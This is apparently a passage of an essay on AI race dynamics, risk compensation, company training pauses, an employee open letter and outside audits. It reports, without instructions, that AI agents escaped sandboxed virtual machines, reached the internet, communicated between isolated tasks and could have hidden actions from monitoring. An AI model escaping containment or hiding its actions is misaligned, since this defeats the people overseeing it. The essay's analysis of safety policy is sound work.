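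Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a *principle of conformity*, by which each member of the group gives weight to the others' views. If the five developers voted, a majority would approve the harmful project only 3% of the time. If they averaged their estimates, the average would be positive about 1% of the time. A developer that can't consult the others can require a higher estimate before going ahead. If all five required an estimate above 0.8, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall to about 17%.

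The calculation assumes independent errors, but AI companies read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are presumably partly correlated. If they all made the same error, five developers would be no more dangerous than one, and voting wouldn't help either. Giving too many people a veto creates the opposite danger, that a worthwhile project is blocked. If the project's true value were +1 and each of five regulators could block it, all five would approve it only 42% of the time.

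### A race between developers

The curse arises without any competition. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams trying to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*.
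3. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The result is safe with probability *s* and a disaster otherwise.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. When *μ* is small, the teams are nearly equal, and the one that skimps most on safety is likely to win.

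Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so this raises the team's expected payoff by *seδ*/*μ*. But the team wins one time in *n*, and its AI is then less safe by *δ*, which reduces its expected payoff by *δ*/*n*. The two effects are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), and if that is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

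With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time and then succeeds half the time, so its expected value is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would get 0.5. But if only one did, the other could lower its safety to about 0.82 and raise its expected value to 0.54. Both teams would prefer that both choose complete safety, but neither will choose it alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios describes AI companies as being in one.

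Knowing more changes what teams choose. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). If every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it takes hardly any precautions in a close race. In both cases, safety can't exceed 1. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
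|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every row. More surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' can lower or raise the risk. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the risk is about 5% when teams know only their own capability but 12% when everyone's is public.

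These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race, a single winner and one choice of safety, whereas real companies release a series of systems and can learn from failures. The model is more useful for showing how enmity affects risk. With two teams that know nothing, halving *e* removes the whole 50% risk without any improvement in safety technology. An agreement to share the benefits of advanced AI might therefore make development much safer, because losing the race would matter less.

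### Taking more risk when protected

A developer may also accept more risk because it has a safeguard. This tendency to be less careful when protected is called *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had failed to reduce deaths because protected drivers drove more dangerously. Later research on seat belts generally found a smaller effect or none, and seat belts clearly save lives.

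The effect could easily be larger for AI, because companies often build safeguards so they can give a system more freedom. Suppose a sandbox makes each task a tenth as likely to cause harm. If the company responds by giving its agents 20 times as many risky tasks, the expected harm doubles.

There is little evidence that this happens in AI. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July after rebuilding one service. Both fit the theory, but a company that grants more access after improving its safeguards may be right that the access has become safer. No controlled study of AI companies distinguishes between these explanations.

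OpenAI has reported a related effect, in which computing power shifted to other models after it restricted one. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra, then its upcoming model, because of early evidence that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analyzed. But researchers found other uses for the chips, and the computing power for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. The shift wasn't reckless, and the other models were probably less dangerous, but looking only at Astra would greatly overstate how much the company had slowed down.

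A company could test for risk compensation by introducing a new safeguard to different teams at different times. It would record the permissions each team gave its agents before and after getting the safeguard, and how much harm the agents attempted. If teams with the safeguard granted so much more access that total harm stayed the same, the safeguard would be increasing productivity without improving safety.

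### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI shuts down the service that runs agents' code during training, then restores it with tight restrictions. |
| Late July to August | It pauses reward-based training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. |
| August 7 | It limits Astra to more secure research environments. |
| August 18 | It announces stronger isolation and monitoring. Many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run stay on hold. |
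| September 20 | An agent in training reaches a public chatbot. OpenAI then stops that run. |
| September 25 | OpenAI discloses the incident and a pause in all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. |
| October 1 | It resumes training with internet access barred. |

The first pause caused "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff examined each workload separately before deciding whether it could resume, and moved safety work into the new environments first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the pause might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically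 because of its hacking abilities.

So the prediction that developers won't keep powerful AI confined is too sweeping. But OpenAI tightened its restrictions only after its agents had escaped, and the improvements it announced in August had failed by September 20. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this failure was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the improvements.

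The second pause covered more activity than the first, though training resumed only six days after OpenAI announced the pause. The company had required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system in search of others before restarting. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents used in these attacks found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that the company fixed the flaws. These tests and fixes gave OpenAI a much better basis for restarting than it had in July.

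However, nobody outside the company had to confirm the result. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups said publicly in October that they hadn't verified this.

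OpenAI also said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That is candid, and better than promising that the problem is over. But if each pause follows an escape, the policy is safe only as long as people can recover from every escape.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

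When Anthropic disclosed Claude's unintended actions on real websites in October, it also said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic responded to fairly minor harm with a broad restriction, as a cautious developer should.

The suspension was also one of the easier restrictions to keep, because a test can often use a copy of a website and no customer loses anything. It applied only to evaluations, although some of Claude's unintended actions had happened during ordinary internal use, where staff want the model to reach real systems. A company would show more resolve by withdrawing access that its programmers or customers depend on every day.

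### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, frontier lab employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reports 1,224 signatures. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

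By one count on the day of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. The organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these figures don't show what the average employee thinks. Several signatories explained why they want the option of slowing down. A Google DeepMind researcher wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

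Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter is far too mild. He compares AI to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether its chance of destroying civilization is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and says the authorities would close such a bridge immediately. He also objects to the letter's mention of security measures and oversight, because he thinks neither would contain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but replies that many people wouldn't have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it, and that security and oversight are necessary even if insufficient.

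Other critics doubt the letter will have any effect. It doesn't specify what a slowdown would involve, and one of Mowshowitz's readers compared it to the letters physicists signed against nuclear weapons, which had little influence. Another reader, who speaks to policymakers, replied that such public statements are very useful because they make it politically easier for officials to act. The economic obstacles are also large. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

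OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Some people concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the whole effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls this a conspiracy theory and gives most of the credit to two other organizations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. OpenAI's help with the wording doesn't establish its motive, which could have been a sincere wish for coordination, a wish to influence future rules, or both.

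A developer can sign such a letter and keep building without being hypocritical. In the race model, each team would accept a restriction that bound everyone but reject the same restriction if it bound only that team. The letter is good evidence that many developers are worried, but because it commits signatories to nothing, it gives no reason to expect that they will keep a particular restriction.

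### What binding rules and outside audits would change

A binding rule could change the incentives in the race model. If the two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both had to choose complete safety, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero, and each team's expected value would double. A promise by only one team would achieve much less, because the other could skimp on safety and win more often.

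The penalty for breaking the rule would also have to be large enough. Suppose that restarting a month early is worth $500 million to a company and that inspectors would catch it half the time. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion for the company to lose money on average by restarting early.

OpenAI moved its chips to other models within a week of the Astra restrictions, so a limit on one named model may leave the total amount of risky work almost unchanged. A better rule would apply to every system above a given level of ability, including those the company never plans to release. It would also state in advance what evidence would end a pause.

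Outside audits would help with the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of the five developers considering a project worth −1 also needs its own auditor's approval. The auditors are no more accurate than the developers, but their errors are independent. The chance that a given developer and its auditor both make a large enough mistake is about 2.5%, so the chance that any of the five goes ahead falls from 58% to 12%. However, the chance that a given developer goes ahead with a project worth +1 would also fall, from 84% to 71%.

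An auditor who reads only the company's own test results will share many of its errors, so the audit will be much less useful. Auditors therefore need to run their own attacks, see what staff reported internally, and check repairs. Under this system, OpenAI could not have restarted in October until a group like METR or Redwood had verified that the gap was closed. That check might have taken weeks, and a company would resist it unless its rivals faced the same delay.

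Auditors should also be careful about what they publish. In the race model, revealing which team is ahead can make the others cut corners, but confirming that every team has its safeguards running would make an agreement easier to trust. MIRI has been studying a technical way to check. A neural network's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the company reports enough detail, so inspectors could rerun a sample and see whether the results match. This might expose a company that lied about what its chips were doing, though it would not by itself show that the work was safe.
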